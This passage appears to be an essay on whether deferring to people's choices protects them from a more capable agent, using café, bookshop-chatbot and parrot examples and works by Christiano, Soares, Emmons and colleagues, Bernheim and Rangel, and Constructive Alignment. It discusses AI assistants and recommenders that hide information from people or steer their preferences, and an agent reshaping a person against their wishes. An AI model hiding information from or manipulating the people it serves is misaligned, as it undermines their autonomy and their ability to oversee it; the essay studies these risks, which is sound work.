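This could happen without any lies or threats. Suppose a café customer always likes her coffee best with one more spoonful of sugar than she is used to. Her dislike of any other amount is the square of how many spoonfuls it is from that favourite. She starts out used to no sugar, so she likes one spoonful best and accepts it when the café offers it. A month later she is used to one and accepts two, and so on until she takes seven.

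| | Her favourite | Dislike of no sugar | Dislike of seven spoonfuls |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 spoonful | 1 | 36 |
| Once used to seven | 8 spoonfuls | 64 | 1 |

At the start, she would much rather have had no sugar than seven spoonfuls. By the end, she would refuse to go back. Every month the café offered her exactly what she liked best, and she never objected.

Christiano replied that ordinary respect for others doesn't work by granting wishes one at a time. People who try to help some creatures and find that the creatures really dislike it will normally try something else. Respecting someone's preferences also tends to involve respecting their autonomy and self-determination. In his view, an agent can ask the people it wants to help and learn that they don't want it to kill them, without needing a theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

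*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems that people try to switch off. It treats human interference as a credible signal and argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to evading orders that express them.

Christiano's reply works well against outcomes that people can recognise and object to. An agent that asks first, and stops when the answer is no, will not do something that everyone can see is terrible. Consultation can also help the café's customer, if the café asks her at the start whether she would like to end up taking seven spoonfuls. But the café has to know where the steps lead, tell her, word the question fairly, and ask before her tastes have changed. Christiano's safeguards therefore depend on the agent wanting honest answers, and he was describing agents that do.

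Soares's argument shows that consent to every step doesn't guarantee an acceptable end, but not that such chains of steps are common or that an agent that cared about people would create one. The coffee example depends on a customer with unusual tastes and a café that kept offering more sugar. Such changes also aren't always bad. Someone who gradually comes to love difficult music may end up with a collection they would have hated at the start, and most people would call that an education. To object to the customer ending up at seven spoonfuls, we need some reason besides her earlier dislike of them, such as the harm to her health or the café's profit on sugar.

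Christiano and Soares were also partly answering different questions. Christiano asked whether an agent that tried to help would do something the beneficiaries considered as bad as death, while Soares asked whether the result would be good by the standards the beneficiaries would hold on reflection. An agent could easily pass the first test and fail the second. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that an AI system with random aims might keep people alive and change them rather than kill them.

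### Are enough choices reachable?

The argument from reachable choices would matter little if a more capable agent could rarely get the weaker agent to make the choices it wanted. The experiments give this objection some support, since decoys and labels mostly affected choices that were already close, and firm preferences usually did not change.

The more capable agent needs only one choice that it can steer the weaker agent towards and that it prefers to what it would otherwise get. Two options that the weaker agent finds almost equally good may differ greatly in value to the more capable agent. For example, a diner may hardly care which of two wines to order, while the restaurant makes £2 on one and £12 on the other. If the restaurant steers the diner towards the second wine, the order reflects the restaurant's profits more than the diner's tastes.

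Most of the experiments also changed only one or two inputs and kept the main options fixed. A more capable agent can leave out the chooser's favourite option or combine many inputs. Twenty on-or-off features of presentation give over a million arrangements. Many will have the same effect, but an agent with a good model of the chooser can search for the few that have a different effect.

More choices also become reachable over time. An experiment that lasted only the first day would have correctly found that the café's customer wouldn't accept seven spoonfuls, but it wouldn't have shown what she would accept seven months later.

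The objection is right about many everyday decisions. Someone who knows the options well, has a strong preference and can get advice elsewhere is hard to steer, and deferring to their choice protects them. That protection weakens as one agent gains control over more of the other's inputs. Deference protects a pet parrot less than a café customer, for example, because the parrot can't leave its cage.

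### Does a well-meaning agent have a motive to steer?

An agent that wants only what is good for the chooser can still have a reason to steer. In the hotel example, Rob does best with honest answers if it cares about the preferences Alice already has. But Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant with exactly the same goals as a human can sometimes do best by limiting what the human sees. They call an action interference if it leaves the human with less information than another action that would otherwise have the same effects. They find three reasons an assistant might interfere.

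The assistant may know something that it can communicate only by hiding something else. A waiter who shares no language with a customer might cover part of the menu to show that those dishes have run out. The customer can no longer read the descriptions, but a customer who knows the waiter's habit learns that the dishes are unavailable, which is more useful. Emmons and colleagues show that this can happen even when the human acts optimally.

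An assistant may also hide information to find out what someone wants. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheaper camera and one with a better lens, but the cheaper camera comes with a free gift so good that everybody would choose that camera. If the assistant hides the gift, the shopper's choice reveals whether she cares more about price or quality, which may help the assistant with many later purchases. Emmons and colleagues prove that this motive disappears if the human acts optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers.

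The third reason is that people make mistakes. In a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, people usually choose the better option but make more errors when two options are close in value. Suppose option A is better than B by either 1 or 5 points, with equal probability, and the odds of choosing A are e (about 2.72) raised to the difference in points that the person expects.

| What the person knows | Chance of choosing B | Average loss |
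|---|---|---|
| The exact difference | 13.8% | 0.151 |
| Only the average difference, 3 | 4.7% | 0.142 |

An assistant that wants the best for this person will hide the exact difference. Hiding the difference makes the decision easier and slightly improves the result, but also makes the person's preference for A look more dependable than it would be with full information.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities, though with more uncertainty, but a person who doesn't know the policy may get those probabilities wrong. They also found in an experimental model that assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere. If this holds outside the model, the incentive may be strongest in assistants that know much more than the people they help.

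Soares gave another reason to expect well-meaning agents to steer others' preferences. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires. Parents and teachers shape preferences for similar reasons, so an agent with good intentions may still want to change what others prefer.

Armstrong has described a more extreme case, in which an agent knows exactly what a person wants and never tries to change it. Suppose the person's own choices get them 70% of what they could achieve by their own standards. If the agent can raise that to 100% by turning them into a perfect maximiser of the same goals, it has a reason to do so, by surgery if necessary. Many people would object because they value their identity and don't want to be coerced. The agent would hold back only if its account of what they want gave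 enough weight to that objection.

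## Can deference be made to withstand manipulation?

Suppose a shopper asks an online bookshop's chatbot for something to read, and a publisher pays the shop for every copy of novel A it sells. If the chatbot describes all the books in the same way, the shopper buys novel B. If it describes A at length and gives each of the others one dull line, she buys A. In both cases, she ranks book C, a guide to drainage law, last. So if the shop only has to respect her choice, it can still sell her A.

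A stricter rule would make the shop respect something harder to manipulate than a single choice. The shop might have to respect the choices she makes however it presents the books, the range of books available to her, the tastes she would have had without the chatbot, or what she would approve of on reflection.

### Counting only robust choices

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a ranking based only on preferences that presentation doesn't reverse. Option x ranks above option y if, under every admissible frame, the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu. A frame is admissible if we accept the choices a person makes under it as a guide to what is good for them.

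| Menu | Equal descriptions | One-sided description |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | B | A |

The shopper never takes C when A or B is available, so A and B both rank above C. Her choice between A and B depends on the description, so neither ranks above the other.

Suppose the shop tries a third presentation, in which C is already in her basket when she arrives, and she leaves it there. She now sometimes takes C when A or B is available, so neither ranks above C any longer, and no ranking is left. One extra presentation has this effect even if she would reject C under a hundred others.

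Bernheim and Rangel's ranking never contains a cycle. Suppose it placed x above y, y above z and z above x, and someone offered all three. The chooser couldn't take y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But choosers always take something, even if one of the options is to take nothing, so there can be no such cycle. Someone who uses this ranking to decide for others therefore can't fall victim to a money pump, even if the people they decide for could.

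Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice made under an admissible frame leaves at least as many pairs unranked. If a person's inconsistencies are small, their ranking is close to ordinary revealed preference. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which the median valuation of a coffee mug was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and money, and $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it. If one person's valuation varied over that range, the mug would rank above $3 and below $8 but would be unranked against $5.

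But this ranking does little to stop steering. Suppose the shop may sell the shopper any book that doesn't rank below another available book. If only the first two frames are admissible, the shop can't sell her C, but it can still use the one-sided description to sell her A, because A doesn't rank below B. In general, the rule allows any choice that the shop can obtain with an admissible frame, so it prevents only steering that uses an inadmissible one.

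A stricter rule would let the shop move her from one book to another only if the new one ranks higher. This would stop the shop from steering her from B to A, but it would also stop a friend from steering her from A to B. And someone would have to decide which of the two books she started from.

### Which frames to exclude

Excluding frames can only add rankings, because a preference then has to hold in fewer situations. Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding a situation if the chooser misunderstands what is on offer, for example because of poor attention, a failure of memory or a wrong forecast. If someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, but the room was dark, we should go by the choice they made when none of it was in writing. American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step in front of a car have not shown that they want to be hit. Evidence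 of a misunderstanding could come from brain research, from a simple test of what the person knew, or from the person's own statement that they made a mistake.

This works well if the chatbot lies about the price of A, but less well for the one-sided description, because the shopper may understand what all three books are. Bernheim and Rangel mention that an analyst might also exclude situations that manipulate the chooser, but the test they develop is for errors in processing information. To exclude the description as manipulative, we would need an independent account of manipulation, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

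Asking the shopper which description she would rather choose by only gives us another choice, made under a frame of its own. Adding that choice to the record can only remove rankings, unless we decide that choices about choices count for more than ordinary ones. Bernheim and Rangel argue that nothing in her choices can justify that decision, since a further choice about which kind should count would raise the same question.

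Deferring to the more frequent choice doesn't help either. There is no natural way to count frames, and a rare one may be the clearest. The shop could also show its one-sided description a million times and the equal one once.

Robustness to frames offers even less protection against a keeper who controls an animal's body. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as one of the circumstances that determine what an option is worth, rather than as a frame. On this view, a starved parrot's choice can be a sound guide to what is good for it in that state. But a ranking based on such choices doesn't establish whether the keeper was entitled to starve it.

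### Looking for a true preference under the errors

Many economists would go further and work out what the shopper would have chosen if she had made no errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. In the version they discuss most, by Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the preferences that count are the ones a person would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

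Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as picking a more expensive energy tariff when companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs. But many inconsistent choices aren't so obviously wrong. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, whatever the time of delivery. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't tell us whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake.

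To test the idea of a true preference, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, information, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he has no true preference to discover. He still feels drawn to the more prominent food and makes no error of reasoning if he takes it, so removing Joe's errors needn't remove the effect of the display.

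Even if a rational person must always have a preference, and SuperReasoner should make one up if necessary, we could not find out which one he would make up, and it would hardly be one Joe already had. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology, and that we have no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

This criticism doesn't undermine every use of purified preferences, since an adviser can correct a customer's arithmetic without any theory of an inner agent. The criticism is strongest where a small push from a seller is enough to change the choice, because in those cases the reasons often don't clearly favour either option. The shopper's choice between two novels may well be one of them.

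### Protecting opportunity

Robert Sugden, one of the three economists who criticise purification, has proposed that we stop using preferences as the standard. According to *Taking psychology seriously*, he holds that more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their decisions reveal consistent preferences. The clearest case is a menu that keeps every old option and adds another.

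A major advantage of this opportunity criterion is that an inspector can apply it without knowing what the shopper wants, by comparing last year's catalogue with this year's to see whether the shop has withdrawn anything. The criterion also counts against one of the most powerful ways to steer a chooser, leaving out the option they would otherwise take. A keeper who stops offering fruit has reduced the parrot's opportunities, even if the parrot eats its seed happily.

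But having many options doesn't prevent steering. In the e-book experiment, all five groups chose from the same catalogue, yet the share of readers who took a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61%. By this criterion, the groups were equally well served. Even a decoy such as camera C, which drew customers towards camera B, counts as a benefit to them because it gave them a third option.

Extra options can also stop people from choosing something they would otherwise choose. Bernheim and Rangel give an example, loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, of someone who buys strawberry jam when the shop offers only one other flavour but buys nothing when it offers thirty, even though strawberry is still available.

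It also isn't obvious when an option counts as available. People who faced the aggressive sign-up screens could decline the data-protection plan, but only after getting through a countdown and a trick question. If an option counts as available whenever customers have some way to reach it, a seller can make the choices it doesn't want them to make very hard to reach. Requiring that options be reasonably easy to reach means someone must decide how easy, and the answer will depend on the customer.

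Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, argue that Sugden's criterion largely neglects context and personal agency. They contrast it with the work of the economist James Buchanan, which emphasises the abilities people need to navigate their options. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a similar objection. It argues that people need certain capabilities, as well as options, to have the sense of control over their actions that Sugden values.

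A defender of the criterion can reply that adults are responsible for what they do with their opportunities, and that a shop which leaves every book within reach has done enough. The disagreement is over how much an option is worth to someone if the person offering it can predict that they won't take it. B's presence in the catalogue protects the shopper if she might notice the one-sided description and look further, but not if the shop can reliably prevent her from doing so.

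The reply doesn't apply to choosers who can't take responsibility for their choices. For example, chocolate is poisonous to parrots, so a keeper who adds it to a parrot's food bowls gives the bird more opportunity but may kill it.

### Limiting influence against a baseline

Another approach lets the chatbot influence the shopper but limits how far it may change her preferences. *Constructive Alignment* compares a person's preferences under an AI system with those they would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. It measures the distance between the two at each moment and sets fixed limits on both the sum of these distances and the size of any single one.

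Suppose a number from 0 to 100 measures how much the shopper likes crime novels, which are profitable for the shop. Under the baseline, this number would stay at 40. The budget for four weeks is 18 and the cap is 12.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum of distances from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short campaign | 50 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Small lasting change | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 20 |

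The short campaign stays within both limits. The lasting change is never more than half as large as the campaign's peak, but it exceeds the budget because the formula counts it again every week. Over a year, it would add up to 260. The budget therefore suits a society that worries about permanent changes in taste, but it does not distinguish a lasting obsession from a lasting love of books.

The paper describes the cap as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but the formula limits how far the person is from the baseline, so a system could use up the whole allowance in one step. The formula also compares averages. A system equally likely to push the shopper's taste to 0 or to 80 would leave her average at 40, and the measured distance would be zero. *Constructive Alignment* presents its formulas as a starting point and leaves open the choice of distance measure, limits and baseline,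 so a better measure might fix both problems.

### Who sets the baseline

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Suppose the chatbot brings the shopper's liking for crime novels to 52, and the cap is 5.

| Baseline | Her liking under the baseline | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the shop | 40 | 12 |
| A random selection of books | 44 | 8 |
| The shop's present home page | 50 | 2 |

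The same chatbot breaks the rule under two of the baselines and satisfies it under the third. A shop that could choose its own baseline would pick its current home page, which already promotes crime novels.

No way of presenting the books is completely neutral. An alphabetical list favours authors whose names come early in the alphabet, and a list of bestsellers favours books that publishers have already advertised. A random selection favours whoever publishes the most titles, which a publisher could exploit by adding many more to the catalogue. The cafeteria director in Thaler and Sunstein's example has the same problem, because some food has to go at the front of the counter.

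Earlier researchers chose particular baselines. Micah Carroll and others (2022) penalised a recommender system for shifting users' preferences in ways that random recommendations would not, according to Ashton and Franklin's *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). Tom Everitt and others (2021) showed that a system has no incentive to manipulate preferences if it serves the preferences people would have had without it. The care-home manager in the previous section would then have no reason to make the residents love television, because the bonus would still depend on how often they went out.

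Removing the incentive in this way seems better than measuring distances, because it leaves accidental and welcome changes alone. But the system has to estimate what people would have wanted in circumstances that never occurred, and keep serving those preferences after the real ones have changed, so a resident who has sincerely taken up painting would still get outings.

Education shows most clearly that the baseline has to include a judgement about which changes are good. If the baseline is no teaching, a good teacher will change the pupil more than the limit allows. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the baseline in education might instead be a human tutor, which would let an AI tutor change a pupil about as much as a human would. But a tutor who loves Latin and one who loves business would change the same pupil in different directions, so whoever picks the baseline tutor decides what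 the pupil may come to want.

A distance also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Helping someone give up gambling may move their preferences just as far as getting them addicted did. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough in cases of addiction, discrimination or violence, where leaving people as they are may do more harm than changing them. For some animals, it is hard even to say what no intervention would mean. A farmed hen has never lived without a farmer, so we can't compare its preferences with those it would have had if left alone.

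The paper also discusses a rule that doesn't rely on distances. Carroll and others suggested in another work that a system should act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, with different possible preferences in place of frames, and it has the same weakness, since a change is ruled out if it is worse than doing nothing by even one set of preferences. Doing nothing always passes, so the rule would probably recommend it much of the time.

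### Asking what the chooser would endorse

Ashton and Franklin object that baselines can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like them would change his preferences a lot, and he would welcome the change. His wish to like mushrooms is a meta-preference, a preference about another preference. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. He might be happy to come to like mushrooms by trying good recipes, but not through subliminal advertising.

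Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change someone's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. Film classification works a little like this, since content warnings let people avoid films that would affect them in ways they don't want. A system could also show people the preferences it has inferred and let them correct mistakes. If it inferred a love of 1970s musicals from a few evenings' viewing, a user could say those evenings were an exception.

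This approach handles education better than a limit on distance does. Someone who enrols in a course on jazz wants their tastes to change, and the teacher needs no baseline to justify changing them. It also fits the complaint people often make about manipulation, that someone changed them without asking.

But a more capable agent can influence meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change what someone wants to want and then get genuine consent to the other preference changes. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change even that. Nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. The proposal also depends on an honest forecast, and often only the more capable agent can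 make one.

Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who loves trashy novels and faintly wishes they didn't may be better off reading them.

### Before or after?

Whether a person approves of an influence can depend on when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* includes a condition that evaluates a whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. This allows for education, because adults can be grateful for lessons they hated as children. But any system that makes people pleased with what it did to them also meets the condition. The café example would meet it if the customer were asked after her seventh spoonful of sugar. The paper combines this condition with the limits on influence, so how well its proposal handles such cases depends partly on the baseline.

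Asking people beforehand would protect the café's customer, but it gives too much authority to people who don't yet know what they are turning down. A child who has never played the piano may refuse lessons, and a hen that has never been outside may stay in its cage.

Requiring approval both before and after would stop the café and most engineered enthusiasm, but it would also stop the piano lessons. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under certain conditions, their ranking is the same as requiring agreement among all the "selves" that a person's different frames bring out. Requiring approval at several times likewise requires agreement among the person's earlier and later selves, so each added time gives another self a chance to object.

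Disclosure, which means telling people what happened and asking whether they still approve, may not avoid this problem, because their answer also depends on inputs that someone else can control. In the e-book experiment, the researchers wrote the explanation, decided when to give it and chose what readers could take instead of the book.

### Reflection also has inputs

Perhaps we should ask what the shopper would approve of under ideal conditions, rather than what she approves of today. These conditions typically include full information, rational reflection, plenty of time and no pressure. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, a very powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent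 that their wishes would then agree.

This approach works best when a choice depends on a simple mistake. If the shopper bought A only because she wrongly believed it had won a prize, we can be fairly confident that a better-informed version of her would have bought something else.

With harder choices, the outcome of reflection may depend on how a person reflects. Infante and colleagues describe how Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, reflected on four gambles that seemed to refute his theory. He first saw them as prizes and probabilities. Like many people, he preferred the first gamble to the second, and the fourth to the third. He then assigned the same prizes to a hundred lottery tickets.

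| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Third | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Fourth | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12–100 pay the same in the first gamble as in the second, and the same in the third as in the fourth, so Savage concluded that they shouldn't affect either choice. The two choices are otherwise identical, so someone who prefers the first gamble to the second should also prefer the third to the fourth.

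Describing the gambles as lottery tickets gave Savage no new facts about them, but it made him see the choice differently. This may well be the better description, since it shows a pattern that is hard to see in the probabilities. But we turned to reflection to avoid having to judge which description is better. Someone who controlled which description Savage saw, or when he stopped thinking, would have had some control over what he wanted on reflection.

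The conditions for ideal reflection are also disputable. Franklin and colleagues argue that requirements such as calm and plenty of time are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they could reasonably reject an idealised self who decides everything calmly. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this by letting people's wishes also guide how the system extrapolates, but those wishes also depend on inputs that a more capable agent could change.

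Even a sincere question can change what it is meant to measure. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) describes someone who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep it all, and who splits it to avoid feeling guilty. This person might be happiest if someone else gave them the whole prize, because they would then get the money without the guilt. We can't find out by asking whether they want this, because saying yes would make them responsible for the result and bring back the guilt. So even an honest agent with unlimited patience may be unable to learn everything about a person's well-being from their choices.

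### Animals and infants

A parrot can accept or resist what its keeper does, but it probably has no view about whether it ought to like fruit. Nobody can explain to it that eating only seed for a year will change its tastes. It can endorse the keeper's choices only by continuing to eat, and it would do that whether or not the keeper had treated it well.

Idealising the parrot doesn't help much, because a bird that understood nutrition and had thought about its diet would be so unlike the real one that its wishes might be a poor guide to the real bird's needs. Infants present a similar problem. Infante and colleagues point out that a two-year-old who wants more chocolate isn't making a mistake, because the wish makes sense given every reason the child can understand. A parent who refuses is acting on the child's interests, not on a preference the child would have after correcting some error.

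When we can't rely on an individual's decisions, Bernheim and Rangel suggest looking at what similar individuals choose when nothing impairs their judgement, after checking that they react to experiences in similar ways. For a caged hen, these might be hens that know both the cage and the outside run. This is better than guessing, and it doesn't require the hen to reflect. But the keeper still has to decide which hens are similar enough and which had a fair chance to learn. The method works less well for infants, because nobody their age has sounder judgement, and adults want different things.

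### One shopper and four rules

In the case of the shopper who bought novel A after reading the one-sided description, the four rules give different answers.

| Rule | Does it object to the sale? | What it requires someone to know | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count robust choices | Only if the description is inadmissible | What she chooses under many presentations | Whoever decides which presentations count |
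| Protect opportunity | Not if B was easy to find | What she could have bought, and with how much effort | Whoever selects the stock |
| Limit influence | If the chatbot changed her by more than the limit | What she would have wanted without it | Whoever sets the baseline and the limit |
| Ask for endorsement | If she disapproves | Her response to an honest account of what happened | Whoever words the account and decides when to ask |

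The opportunity rule is the easiest to enforce but the least likely to help her. Her problem wasn't a lack of options, and the shop can comply without changing the chatbot. The rule does protect her if she or a friend knows how to search.

The limit on influence could also miss the sale if it applied only to her tastes, because the description might sell her one book without changing how much she likes crime novels. *Constructive Alignment* also allows for a measure that compares what people would do in a fixed situation, but a single purchase needn't change that either. A limit on the description's effect on purchases would be more useful, and an auditor could check it without knowing anybody's true preferences. The shop would show a random group of customers the equal descriptions, and the auditor would compare how many people in each group bought A. This would measure the average effect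 of the one-sided description, though not whether it changed this particular shopper's mind.

Endorsement is the only one of the four rules that relies on asking her directly. Her answer is informative only if she has a realistic alternative. The shop could show her equal descriptions of A and B after the sale and offer a free exchange. If she swapped, that would be good evidence that the original description had led her to buy a book she didn't much want. If she kept A, she might really prefer it, or she might have grown attached to a book she already owned, as the students seem to have done with their mugs.

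The rules can offset some of each other's weaknesses. A free exchange helps little unless B is still in stock, and an auditor's comparison can show that an exchange is needed even if nobody complains. But a shop that chose the stock, set the baseline, decided which descriptions were allowed and wrote the disclosure could satisfy all four rules and still sell A. The shopper is therefore protected only if someone outside the shop, such as a regulator, a reviewer or a rival bookseller, does some of this work.
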